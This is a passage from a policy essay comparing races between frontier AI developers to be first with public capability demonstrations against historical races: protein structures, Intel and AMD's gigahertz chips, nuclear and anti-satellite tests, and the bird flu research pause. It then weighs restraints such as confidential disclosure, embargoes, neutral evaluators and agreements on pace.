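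Cockburn and Henderson's results count against simple tit-for-tat, in which each drug company raises its research spending because another has done so. The results don't show that companies ignored their rivals. Cockburn and Henderson point out that theories of strategic competition are compatible with many kinds of behaviour, including weakly correlated spending.

Several differences between the industries may explain why the results differ:

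- Visibility. Anyone could read the capacity of a competitor's new disk drive, whereas drug companies didn't normally publish what they spent on each research programme. A company can react only to what it knows about.
- Benefits from a rival's success. In drug discovery, companies' research was more productive when their rivals' research was going well, which Cockburn and Henderson take as a sign that knowledge spread between them. A company that learns from its rivals' discoveries loses less by coming second.
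- Cost of changing course. Each drug company's investment in a programme changed slowly, and Cockburn and Henderson think the cost of adjusting it was one reason. A company can't quickly turn a team that studies heart disease into one that studies cancer.
- Stage of work. Lerner looked at innovation in products for sale, while Cockburn and Henderson looked at the search for promising drugs, years before a company could sell any of them. Companies might race harder in the later clinical trials.

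Frontier developers resemble the disk drive makers in most of these respects. Their results are public, their products are already on sale, and they can change course even faster. They can move computing power from one problem to another without retraining staff, as OpenAI did when it took up the Millennium problems. Developers do learn from each other's published work, as drug companies did, but rivals can learn little from a demonstration that reveals only a score.

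Races also seem to be common in computing. Thompson and Kuhn developed a way to identify patent races and found many, particularly in information technology. The winners did more follow-on research, and it stayed closer to the subject of the patent. However, two companies can race for the same patent without knowing about each other, so the number of races doesn't measure how often companies react to a rival.

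### Rushed protein structures

Competition can make research less careful as well as faster. The best evidence comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when teams collected their data, when they submitted their structures, and how the structures score on objective measures of quality, such as fineness of detail.

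Hill and Stein counted two teams as being in a priority race if they were working on the same or a very similar protein and the losing team submitted its structure before the winner's became public. About 8% of 16,215 newly solved structures from ordinary laboratories were in such races. The count misses races in which one team gave up early. It also misses cases where a scientist may rush because of a competitor who turns out not to exist.

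They therefore relied mainly on how important a protein looked beforehand. They predicted how often other scientists would cite its structure, using features such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished the structures of the more important proteins sooner, and those structures were of lower quality.

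Difficulty alone does not appear to explain why structures of important proteins were of lower quality. When Hill and Stein allowed for the size of each protein, the gap in quality shrank by only about 10%. They also looked at 4,219 structures from publicly funded groups whose task was to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups cared less about being first and published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. As the proteins became more important, the quality of these groups' structures fell much less than at other laboratories. It should have fallen just as steeply if difficulty were the whole explanation.

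| Comparison | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Important and less important proteins, ordinary laboratories | About 2½ months less | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in the mapping groups | Over 4 months less | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Extra competition for human proteins | About 2 months less | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Survey of structural biologists: rival likely or unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower on a list of checks |

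The second row gives the best estimate of competition's effect, which is about three-fifths of the difference in quality. Hill and Stein think this estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because the mapping groups may have cared a little about being first.

The survey in the last row was a randomised experiment. Hill and Stein told some scientists that another team was almost certainly working on the same project and told others that this was unlikely, then asked how long they would take and which checks they would do. Only 309 of just over 3,000 structural biologists completed the survey, and they described what they would do in a hypothetical case. In a larger survey of 8,237 researchers, competition shortened the planned time in every field.

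Other scientists eventually repaired most of the damage by solving the structures of the same proteins again. But improving a structure usually means repeating the experiment from the beginning, which costs about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

They also explain that the same thing should happen elsewhere when researchers agree on which projects matter, coming second is a serious disadvantage, and quality depends on steady work. AI developers clearly agree on some targets, such as famous theorems and standard benchmarks.

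Coming second may not be very damaging. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a protein structure got less attention but were only 2.6% less likely to publish. A frontier developer beaten to a demonstration can likewise still publish its own and sell its model, but it may still rush to be first.

Whether quality depends on steady work varies more from case to case. A computer checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in hours, so extra months would have added little certainty. Safety testing is more like growing crystals, because another month lets testers try more kinds of attack. Mistakes in safety testing are also harder to undo. OpenAI could withdraw three faulty mathematics papers in a day, but withdrawing a model that was released too early doesn't undo the attacks already carried out with it.

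Hill and Stein's results don't imply that fewer public demonstrations would reduce rushing. The scientists in their model can't see each other's progress, so they hurry in case a competitor is about to publish, and the announcement comes only when the race is over. If AI developers stopped demonstrating what they could do, they would still suspect each other of working on the same problems. They might even hurry more, because they would no longer know which problems a rival had already solved.

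### Leaders that copy their followers

A leading company may also have a reason to copy a follower, as in yacht racing. The boat in front can protect its lead by turning when the boat behind turns. Both then sail in much the same wind, so the follower can't overtake by happening to find better wind elsewhere.

Ross and Sharapov (2015), in *When the Leader Follows*, used races between two boats to study copying by a leader as a business strategy. They argue that a leader can stay in front by copying its follower, even if nothing pressures it to conform. The copying is rivalry-based because the leader doesn't need to believe that the follower knows better, only to make sure that whatever happens to one boat happens to both.

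OpenAI's work on the Millennium problems fits this strategy quite well. If Anthropic's models really had solved two of them, OpenAI would have needed a comparable result to avoid falling behind. If the problems had proved too hard for both companies, neither would have gained on the other. But this explanation works only if OpenAI thought it was ahead, and the two companies were so evenly matched that it is hard to say which one was.

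Copying a rival should be more attractive in AI than in sailing, at least until computing power runs short. A leading yacht that copies a rival has to give up its own preferred route, while a company with enough computers can copy a rival and continue with its own plans.

According to Imperial College London, where both researchers worked, copying may be a poor strategy if a company's reputation is at risk or if absolute performance matters more than rank. Both conditions apply to dangerous AI. A yacht can win by a second however slowly it sails, but a developer with slightly better safeguards than its rival may still cause a disaster.

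There are also more than two frontier developers, so research on fleet races is relevant too. *Researchers reveal how the America's Cup teaches businesses about rivalry* (Singleton) describes follow-up work on fleet races in the America's Cup World Series from 2011 to 2013. *Whom should a leader imitate?* (Sharapov and Ross, 2023) combines a computer model with an empirical test and concludes that a leader can help maintain its advantage by copying either the rival most similar to it or the one ranked just behind it. For OpenAI, Anthropic might fit both descriptions.

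### The race to one gigahertz

In March 2000, AMD and its much larger rival Intel both launched personal computer processors that ran at one gigahertz (GHz), or a billion cycles per second. Both companies made chips for the same kind of computer, customers compared the chips by clock speed, and neither company could stay ahead for long.

Intel and AMD had been responding to each other for some time. Intel announced an 800 MHz Pentium III in late December 1999, and AMD announced an 800 MHz Athlon the next month. *AMD Serves Up an 800-MHz Athlon* (Krewell, 2000) notes that AMD charged $849 and Intel $851. The prices are better evidence of a response than the dates. AMD had been giving out samples in December and people already expected the launch, but AMD is unlikely to have chosen almost the same price without looking at Intel's.

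The next round took two days. The main sources for the table are Bekker (2000) in *Intel*, CNNfn's *AMD leads Intel in chip race* (2000), and Computerworld's *Intel matches AMD 1 GHz chip* (2000).

| Date in 2000 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | AMD shows an Athlon running at 1.1 GHz |
| Later in February | Intel shows computers with a 1 GHz Pentium III, and a future chip running at 1.5 GHz |
| Week before 6 March | Several computer makers announce 1 GHz Pentium III machines for the end of March |
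| Monday 6 March | AMD says it is shipping a 1 GHz Athlon for $1,299, and its shares rise 14% |
| Wednesday 8 March | Intel releases its 1 GHz Pentium III for $990 |

Intel can't have developed its chip in response to AMD's announcement, since it had shown working computers with the chip in February. But it probably did bring the launch forward. TWICE had reported in February that Intel would start shipping the chip in the second half of the year, in which case Intel brought the launch forward by months. The computer makers' plans suggested the end of March, in which case it did so by about three weeks.

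AMD may have hurried as well. It announced its chip only days after the computer makers had revealed their plans for Intel's chip, and an early March date would let it launch before Intel. AMD's announcement could therefore have been both a response to Intel and the reason for Intel's next move.

Both companies chose exactly 1 GHz, but this is weak evidence of copying because any company would want to be first to a round number. The speeds Intel skipped are more revealing, because technical progress alone would normally produce smaller steps. Tom's Hardware's *The Giga Battle* (2000) complained that Intel had gone straight from 800 MHz to 1 GHz, and that nobody urgently needed so fast a chip. Intel had planned the 1 GHz chip before AMD's launch that Monday, however, so the jump is evidence of a race to 1 GHz rather than a reaction to the launch.

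Buyers could get very few of the chips at first, especially Intel's. Intel said its processor was available "in limited quantities". A spokesman said that customers would probably have to buy a complete computer directly from one of a few sellers, such as Dell, HP or IBM, according to Computerworld's *Intel 1 GHz PIII edges AMD Athlon*. Intel's chip was $309 cheaper than AMD's, though a low list price costs a company little when it has few chips to sell. The first computers that used Intel's chip cost considerably more, partly because they needed expensive memory.

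AMD promised more chips than Intel. MicroDesign Resources (2000), a publisher of reports on the chip industry, wrote that AMD expected to ship "hundreds of thousands" of processors running at 900 MHz or faster between April and June, and that a significant portion would run at 1 GHz, which suggests at least tens of thousands of 1 GHz chips. Intel expected to ship only limited volumes in those months and large volumes from about July. Both companies said they could meet demand, but Tom's Hardware's *PC processors entered the gigahertz era today in the year 2000* describes months of supply problems at Intel and calls the company's release a "paper launch".

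The rivalry thus changed when Intel announced the chip much more than when most people could buy it. Google also changed only the timing of its Olympiad announcement, but it had a complete result to show, whereas Intel launched a chip it couldn't yet make in large numbers.

It is even easier for AI developers than it was for Intel to announce a product they can't widely supply. A company can announce a powerful model and offer it to a few dozen customers as a limited preview, whether or not it has the computers to serve everyone else. Anyone who tried to order a 1 GHz Pentium III in 2000 soon discovered how scarce it was, but customers could not as easily tell whether a shortage of computing power was the reason for the limits on Mythos Preview.

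## Weapons tests, virus experiments and the agreements to stop them

Governments also publicly demonstrate weapons, and their rivals sometimes respond within days. Unlike AI companies, governments have decades of experience in agreeing to stop. Nuclear tests, anti-satellite tests and a dispute over bird flu research give some idea of when a demonstration prompts a rival to respond and when restraint lasts.

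### Pakistan's reply to India in 1998

India exploded five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan, which had never tested one, announced five explosions on 28 May and a sixth two days later. Pakistan's leaders spent the 17 days after India's first test deciding what to do, according to South Asian Voices, an online magazine. During that time, President Clinton's administration tried to persuade Pakistan not to match India's tests, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Pakistani nuclear tests* (1999).

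Pakistan's leaders said openly that they were responding to India. The Acronym Institute's *Statements by Pakistan* quotes the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, as saying, "Today we have settled the score with India." He also said that India had left Pakistan no choice and that the nation would not have accepted anything less. According to the Pakistani newspaper Daily Times, he later said that Pakistan would not have tested if India hadn't.

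This admission is weaker evidence than a similar one from a company, because Pakistan expected punishment for testing and wanted other countries to blame India. Hours before the tests, it told diplomats that India was about to attack its nuclear sites. The Indian magazine Frontline took this as an attempt to shift the blame in advance.

Pakistan's long wait is better evidence. Abdul Qadeer Khan, its best-known weapons scientist, said the country could have exploded a device at the end of 1984, so it waited more than 13 years, then tested within 17 days of India. A date chosen at random from that period would have had about a one in 290 chance of falling in those 17 days, and it is hard to think of a common cause that would explain the timing. India's tests almost certainly prompted Pakistan's demonstration, but not the research behind it, which Khan attributed to an earlier demonstration,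 India's first nuclear explosion in 1974.

Pakistan seems to have cared how it compared with India. Its six tests equalled India's total, including India's 1974 test, and its foreign minister said that its tests and missiles put it "slightly ahead" in nuclear missile capability. Seismic stations had confirmed only two of the five explosions Pakistan claimed on 28 May, according to Physics World's *Pakistan retaliates with nuclear tests* (1998). That doesn't prove Pakistan exaggerated, because instruments can't easily separate simultaneous explosions.

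The exchange then stopped. The foreign minister had warned that India was preparing another test for July, but none came. India had declared a voluntary moratorium before Pakistan tested, Pakistan declared its own in June, and neither country has tested since. Both had shown they had the bomb. India also had data it expected to help with weapon design and computer simulation, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India-Pakistan* (1998).

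### Four destroyed satellites

Anti-satellite tests followed one another much more slowly. In a destructive direct-ascent test, a state launches a missile from Earth and destroys one of its own satellites. China, the United States, India and Russia have each done this since 2007. China's figures in the table come from the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), and the American and Russian debris counts come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*.

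| Date | State | Altitude | Trackable pieces of debris | Official account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | China | 865 km | 3,536 | Not aimed at any country |
| February 2008 | United States | About 250 km | About 175 | Kept toxic fuel from reaching the ground |
| March 2019 | India | About 280 km | About 130 | Protected India's interests in space; not aimed at any country |
| November 2021 | Russia | About 480 km | Over 1,500 | Debris posed no threat |

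The height of the collision largely determines how long the debris stays in orbit. China's test was the highest, and more than 2,500 pieces from it were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. The foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* puts the total remaining from all the tests by these four countries at 2,773 pieces, so about nine-tenths of them came from China's test.

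The American test looks most like a response to China's, which came 13 months earlier. But the satellite had failed soon after its launch in December 2006, before the Chinese test, so the United States had a separate reason to act. The official reason, destroying the satellite's hazardous fuel, is still a little hard to accept in full, because dead satellites often fall to Earth and no government had shot one down for safety before. Brett (2026) points out in *US Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* that the operation also demonstrated that the United States could use a missile-defence interceptor against a satellite. The United States could have wanted both to demonstrate this and to destroy the fuel.

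China had prepared for its own test by firing the same type of missile in 2005 with no known target and sending one past a satellite in 2006 without hitting it.

India's test came 12 years after China's, so it was not a quick reply. It took place two weeks before voting began in a general election, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced it on television. Some Indian strategists had also worried that a future treaty would favour states that had already tested, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did. If that worry influenced the decision, the prospect of a treaty to stop testing helped cause India's test.

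Even less evidence links Russia's test to India's, which took place nearly three years earlier. The four tests also don't form an escalating series, because none of the later ones matched China's in altitude or debris.

### A pledge that leaves the missiles in place

In April 2022, five months after the Russian test, the United States became the first country to promise not to conduct destructive direct-ascent tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). Canada joined in May, and New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea had followed by October (Arms Control Association, *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban*, 2022). In all, 37 other countries have made the commitment. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine, with nine abstentions, to call on all states to refrain from such tests (SpaceNews).

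That support is less impressive than it sounds, because only one of the four states that had destroyed satellites has made the pledge. China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Most of the other 37 states that made the pledge gave up very little, since they had never carried out such a test.

No state is publicly known to have conducted a destructive direct-ascent test since November 2021. The four tests up to then were about five years apart on average. If tests came at random at that rate, a gap at least this long would occur more than a third of the time, so the pledge may not be the reason for the pause.

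China's behaviour suggests that governments had begun to avoid creating debris long before 2022. China made no promise to do so, but it has tested related missiles more than a dozen times since 2005, and only the 2007 test left long-lived debris. In 2010, for example, it intercepted a ballistic missile, whose fragments fall back to Earth.

The United States stopped destructive anti-satellite tests but kept its interceptors. The Federation of American Scientists explains why a state gives up little through such restraint. Satellites follow predictable paths, so a state that can intercept missiles can be fairly confident of hitting a satellite without practising on one. Rivals already know this, so they would learn little from a destructive test, and the debris would endanger the tester's own satellites.

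The pledge also doesn't cover weapons already in orbit. Russia has put probable prototypes of such weapons into orbit five times since 2017, three of them in 2022 or later, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*. AP (2026) reported that the United States acknowledged for the first time in September 2026 that it had weapons in space too. The Space Force said its aim was deterrence, according to Dinner (2026), in *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*.

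In late October, a Chinese satellite fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, the first publicly known test of its kind, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). It is unclear whether the projectile hit the missile. The test came a month after the American disclosure (Lawrence, *China's recent space test adds to orbital weapon drumbeat*, 2026).

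China can't have built the weapon in reply, because it had launched the satellite in March. It might have timed the test as a reply, but it didn't announce the test, and the public learned of it from anonymous sources in December. A government answering a rival would normally want people to know, although China may have assumed that American sensors would detect the test. President Trump did answer in public, saying, "We're leading in space right now."

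### The nuclear test halt of 1958–1961

A burst of testing preceded the first nuclear moratorium. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, while the United States and Britain continued testing. They then offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a ban were due to open in Geneva. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September and finished a few days after that date. The United States held 77 tests in 1958, up from 32 the year before.

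After that, all three stopped testing for almost three years without a treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume, though he promised to give notice. France, which had not joined the pause, held four tests in the Sahara between February 1960 and April 1961.

On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, citing Western military preparations and the French tests. It began two days later and held more than 50 tests in about two months. One of them, at about 50 megatons, is still the largest explosion people have ever set off. No country could organise that many tests in two days, so the Soviet Union must have prepared for them during the moratorium, which covered only explosions.

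The United States responded with an underground test on 15 September but was not ready to resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. The nuclear powers held 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year. No escalation in the anti-satellite record came close to this scale. The escalation also followed a period of restraint, and the side that had prepared in secret gained a lead of several months.

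The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 was much more durable. Negotiators had failed to agree on inspections, which they needed to tell small underground tests from earthquakes. The Soviet Union offered at most three a year and the United States wanted seven. The negotiators settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and allowed underground tests.

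The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons research. The United States conducted 1,054 tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the official count cited by the Congressional Research Service (2025), and more than 700 of them came after the treaty. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

The largest nuclear powers have voluntarily refrained from all nuclear explosions since the 1990s. A treaty banning them, adopted in 1996, has 179 ratifications but is still not in force, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). The United States has never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

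Suspicion now threatens this halt more than any public demonstration does. In 2025, Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes, according to the American Institute of Physics' news service, AIP. The United States accuses China of carrying out a secret test in June 2020 and using "decoupling" to weaken the shock waves that seismometers detect. China calls the charge unfounded and a pretext for American tests, Singh (2026) reports in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its ability to detect such tests.

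As with OpenAI and the Millennium problems, a government may respond to something its rival never did. Better detection would help only if officials want to know whether the rival acted. The US agencies responsible for the arsenal have said it doesn't need explosive tests, according to the Arms Control Association. The experts in Losey's *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (2025) say other countries would probably follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. Aleshin's *В США провели испытание по обнаружению ядерных взрывов* (2026) reports that Russia has already said it would respond.

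### The bird flu pause

In 2011, two laboratories made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The researchers wanted to know whether it could cause a pandemic. Critics feared a laboratory accident, or that someone would use the published methods to do harm.

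The two groups weren't responding to each other's announcements, since both had sent papers to journals in August, before Fouchier described his results at a conference in September. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both groups to study a question that many flu researchers thought urgent, which explains the timing well.

In December, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced in *Nature* and *Science* that they would pause for 60 days any experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. The pause was meant to give governments and other scientists time to discuss the risks.

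A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured a longer pause and full publication. The US board changed its mind in March, after reading revised versions of the papers, and the journals published them in May and June. So the pause stopped new research while the two leading groups published work they had already finished. This did not address concerns about the published methods, but it made the pause easier to accept, because neither group had to give up credit for its work.

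The 60-day pause lasted a year. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over, except in countries that had not yet decided on their rules. Scientists with US funding had to wait for new American guidelines, which came the following month. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding work of this kind on influenza and two other viruses, so this second pause didn't depend on competitors trusting each other. The funding didn't start again until December 2017.

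Nobody inspected the laboratories in 2012. But scientists get little credit for an experiment they can't publish, and a laboratory that broke the pause would eventually have had to explain when it did the work.

### When restraint lasted

| Agreement | Could others see a violation? | Who took part | Had the leaders got what they wanted? | What it restricted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear halt, 1958 | Usually, but not preparations | Three of the four nuclear powers by 1960 | Only for the moment | Explosions | Collapsed in 1961 |
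| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes | Most states, without France or China | They could go on testing underground | Where states could test | In force |
| Indian and Pakistani halts, 1998 | Usually | Two | Yes | Explosions | Holding |
| Anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Yes | 38 states, one of which had tested | Yes | Tests that create debris | Holding |
| Bird flu pause, 2012 | Mostly on publication | About 40 researchers | Yes, the two leading groups | New experiments | Ended after a year |

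Being able to detect violations isn't enough to stop them. Everyone knew within days that the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing in 1961, but the tests continued. Detection did make the 1963 test ban treaty possible, because each side could check whether the other was complying.

The number of countries in an agreement mattered less than whether it included the countries likely to test. A halt to nuclear testing among three countries collapsed. France, which was not part of it, conducted tests between 1960 and 1961 that were a small part of the world's total but gave the Soviet Union an excuse to resume testing. Dozens of countries have kept the anti-satellite pledge, mostly because they had no plans to break it.

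Parties that had already gained what they wanted from testing were generally the most willing to stop. This is probably the best of the four predictors, though it is easier to apply in hindsight. In 1958 the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and appeared satisfied, but by 1961 it had changed its mind, which an observer could not have known in advance. A halt is also less attractive to a state that hasn't tested yet, and such a state may hurry to test before the rules take effect.

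The two international agreements that have lasted longest among the leading powers restrict side effects of testing. Fallout and debris hurt the tester as well as everyone else, and both agreements let the parties keep improving their weapons. The bird flu pause restricted the research itself and was over within a year, but it was the only one of the five that directly delayed the most worrying work. With so few cases, the difference in how long they lasted could be a coincidence, but a government or company will naturally find it easier to stop demonstrating a capability than to give it up.

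### Where companies differ from states and scientists

Once a state has convinced its enemies that it has a working bomb, it gains much less from convincing them again. A frontier AI developer soon needs another demonstration, because each one helps to sell a model that a rival may overtake within weeks. Restraint may therefore never begin if it depends on the leading developers being satisfied with what they have shown.

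AI demonstrations also produce nothing like the debris from anti-satellite tests. Most of the danger comes from the model, which exists whether or not its developer demonstrates it. A ban on demonstrations could even leave defenders worse off. Software companies repaired flaws because of Mythos Preview, whereas China's destruction of its own satellite made no one else's satellites safer.

Violations would also be harder to detect. A developer can train and test a dangerous model without producing anything like the seismic signal of a nuclear test, and unlike a flu researcher, it can profit from results it never publishes. Rules that covered only public demonstrations would be easy to monitor, but AI companies could obey them and still race in private.

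Companies should in one respect be easier to restrain than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1961. Every frontier developer is subject to at least one government that can order it to stop, whereas no higher authority could give either country such an order. The American funding freeze of 2014 is therefore a closer precedent than any of the weapons agreements, although governments would have less leverage over companies that can pay for their own research.

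## Norms and agreements that could restrain competing demonstrations

Governments can order AI companies to stop, but in 2026 they mostly asked for voluntary commitments. Companies and researchers have proposed several other restraints on competing demonstrations. Some would weaken information-based imitation by changing what rivals learn, and others would weaken rivalry-based imitation by making it less of a disadvantage to come second.

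### Reporting dangers in confidence

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a clearinghouse, the coordinator, for evidence of dangerous abilities in AI systems. Anyone who found such an ability would send the evidence to the coordinator, either voluntarily or because the law required it. The coordinator would pass the noteworthy reports to defenders. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible to respond, and to give the US government and developers an overview of what AI can do.

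If a developer discovered that its unreleased model could break into hospital networks, it would send its test results to the coordinator, which would alert the software's makers and the hospitals' security teams. Competitors would learn nothing, and the developer would get no publicity for them to envy. The scheme would therefore weaken both kinds of imitation. In Ding's model, a confidential channel reduced accident risk much more than public warnings alone did.

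Some of the most important defenders are also competitors. Google makes a web browser and Microsoft makes an operating system, and neither can repair a flaw it doesn't know about. The coordinator could forward flaws without naming the model or company that found them. But many sudden reports of well-hidden flaws would suggest that some developer had a much better system, and with so few candidates, competitors could guess which one.

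The nearest existing practice is a voluntary information-sharing agreement announced in March 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of how it works are public. The agreement suits information about threats all members face, such as a new way to get around safeguards, but is poorly suited to news of a breakthrough, because the members receiving it are the companies most likely to try to match it.

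Nobody can enforce voluntary reporting. Compulsory reporting needs a law and a regulator that can find out what a company has left unreported, probably from its employees. Leaks are another danger, since a rumour was enough to start OpenAI's work on the Millennium problems. Some governments also use software flaws for spying, so a coordinator inside government might face pressure to keep a useful flaw secret. And a developer could report a danger confidentially and then announce it anyway to impress customers.

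### Embargoes and shared release dates

Software security already has a compromise between secrecy and publicity, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the flaw and still gets credit for finding it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The deadline matters as much as the delay, because a maintainer would have less reason to fix a flaw it could keep secret forever.

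Anthropic followed this practice for individual flaws in April 2026, but it didn't delay the news that its model could find them. Delaying that news would have been harder because an ability has no single maintainer, no patch removes it, and a competitor may soon have it too. A 90-day embargo starting on 7 April would have ended on 6 July. By then the public could use both GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking skill, and Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.

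An embargo has to be shorter when competitors are closer behind. If a rival will reach the same ability at a random time, on average six months after the embargo begins, the chance that it does so during a 90-day embargo is 1 − e^(−90/180), or about 39%. If the average is only two months, the chance rises to 78%, and even a 30-day embargo carries a 39% chance.

A shared release date covers everyone who has the result. It addresses rivalry because a company that finishes a week early gains nothing by announcing early. The organisers of the 2025 Olympiad asked only the companies that had entered to observe such a date, and OpenAI hadn't entered.

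A shared announcement date also reveals that a result is coming. OpenAI went from a rumour to a Navier–Stokes proof in less than a week, so a month's notice would give a well-equipped company time to start from nothing and join the announcement. Organisers could prevent this by keeping the subject secret or by recording who already had a result. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed notes since the eighteenth century so that researchers can later prove when they had an idea. A developer could do the same by lodging a cryptographic hash of its result with a neutral body. Credit would then depend on the date of the hash, so developers would have no reason to rush the announcement, but they would still have a strong incentive to rush the research.

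Journals, contest organisers and software maintainers can enforce an embargo by refusing to work with companies that break it, but this is a weak threat to a company that can post its results on its own website.

### Evaluators that don't keep score

Independent testers could take over some of the work of informing the public about what AI can do. To avoid turning the results into a contest, they would test every developer's models with the same time, computing power and safeguards, and publish all the results on a fixed date. They would report which levels of ability each model had reached, without ranking the models. This would help mainly by giving developers better information, because a rival that knows how small a lead is has less reason to panic.

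The small number of tests is another argument against rankings. AISI reported that the first Mythos Preview completed its simulated company network in three of ten runs, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Testers would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 30% success rate and a 60% one. An evaluator that reported only broad levels would therefore lose little information.

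Open Philanthropy defines an evaluation as including the test conditions as well as the tasks, so equal conditions matter. Companies' own scores are a poor substitute for tests run under equal conditions. Anthropic, for example, uses a private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. According to the notes in *Epoch AI*, most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version are internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

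Rivals can also test each other. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety evaluations on the other's models. Felstead points out that these tests covered only publicly released models. A frontier developer's unreleased models are usually the ones outsiders most need to know about.

A fixed reporting schedule creates a deadline, and developers might rush to finish a stronger model in time for it. Evaluators could reduce this pressure by testing whatever model each company was using on a randomly chosen day. They would also need a way to report urgent dangers between publications. At their mid-2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would each release two or three models a quarter, so a quarterly report would often be out of date.

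A developer that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it after a bad result. Giving a government institute a legal right of access would solve this problem, but journalists could still turn published results into a ranking. The tests may also not be good enough. Open Philanthropy has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect.

### Rules for claims

A more modest approach leaves developers free to announce what they like but sets standards for the evidence they offer. A developer would need to have the evidence before making a claim, state how it ran the tests, and publish corrections as prominently as the original claim. These standards address the most harmful kind of escalation, in which companies skip checks to announce sooner.

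When Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious software flaws, a rule might have required it to state how many the maintainers had confirmed so far, who judged the flaws serious and how much human help the model had. Anthropic published hashes of texts it kept hidden, but the hashes can't prove that each text describes a real flaw. A rule could also require the company to reveal every text within, say, a year, and to report how many of the flaws were genuine.

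When a developer states the conditions behind a result, outsiders can criticise it. In November 2026 OpenAI published a graph of its models' progress and admitted that the measurements used a small amount of data. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted this but accepted it was possible.

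The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices in the US, and companies that sell shares to the public face further rules about what they tell investors. It is less clear how these rules would apply to a research post about a model that isn't for sale. Journals and reporters could help by ignoring claims published without test conditions.

Rules of this kind don't restrict accurate claims, so every developer could obey them and still compete to announce the most frightening true result. A company can also choose which accurate result to show, as OpenAI was free to do when it led with its CyberGym score in June.

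### Agreements on pace

Agreements on pace would restrict the models themselves. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as recorded after pretraining, the first stage of training.

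A language model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. Its loss on the actual next fragment is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that fragment. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of its average loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI measures this on internal code that it keeps out of training.

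The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which is a perplexity of about 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76 (perplexity 2.1). Pachocki expects the next important group of abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 (perplexity about 2.0), and thinks pretraining advances are conceivable as soon as 2027.

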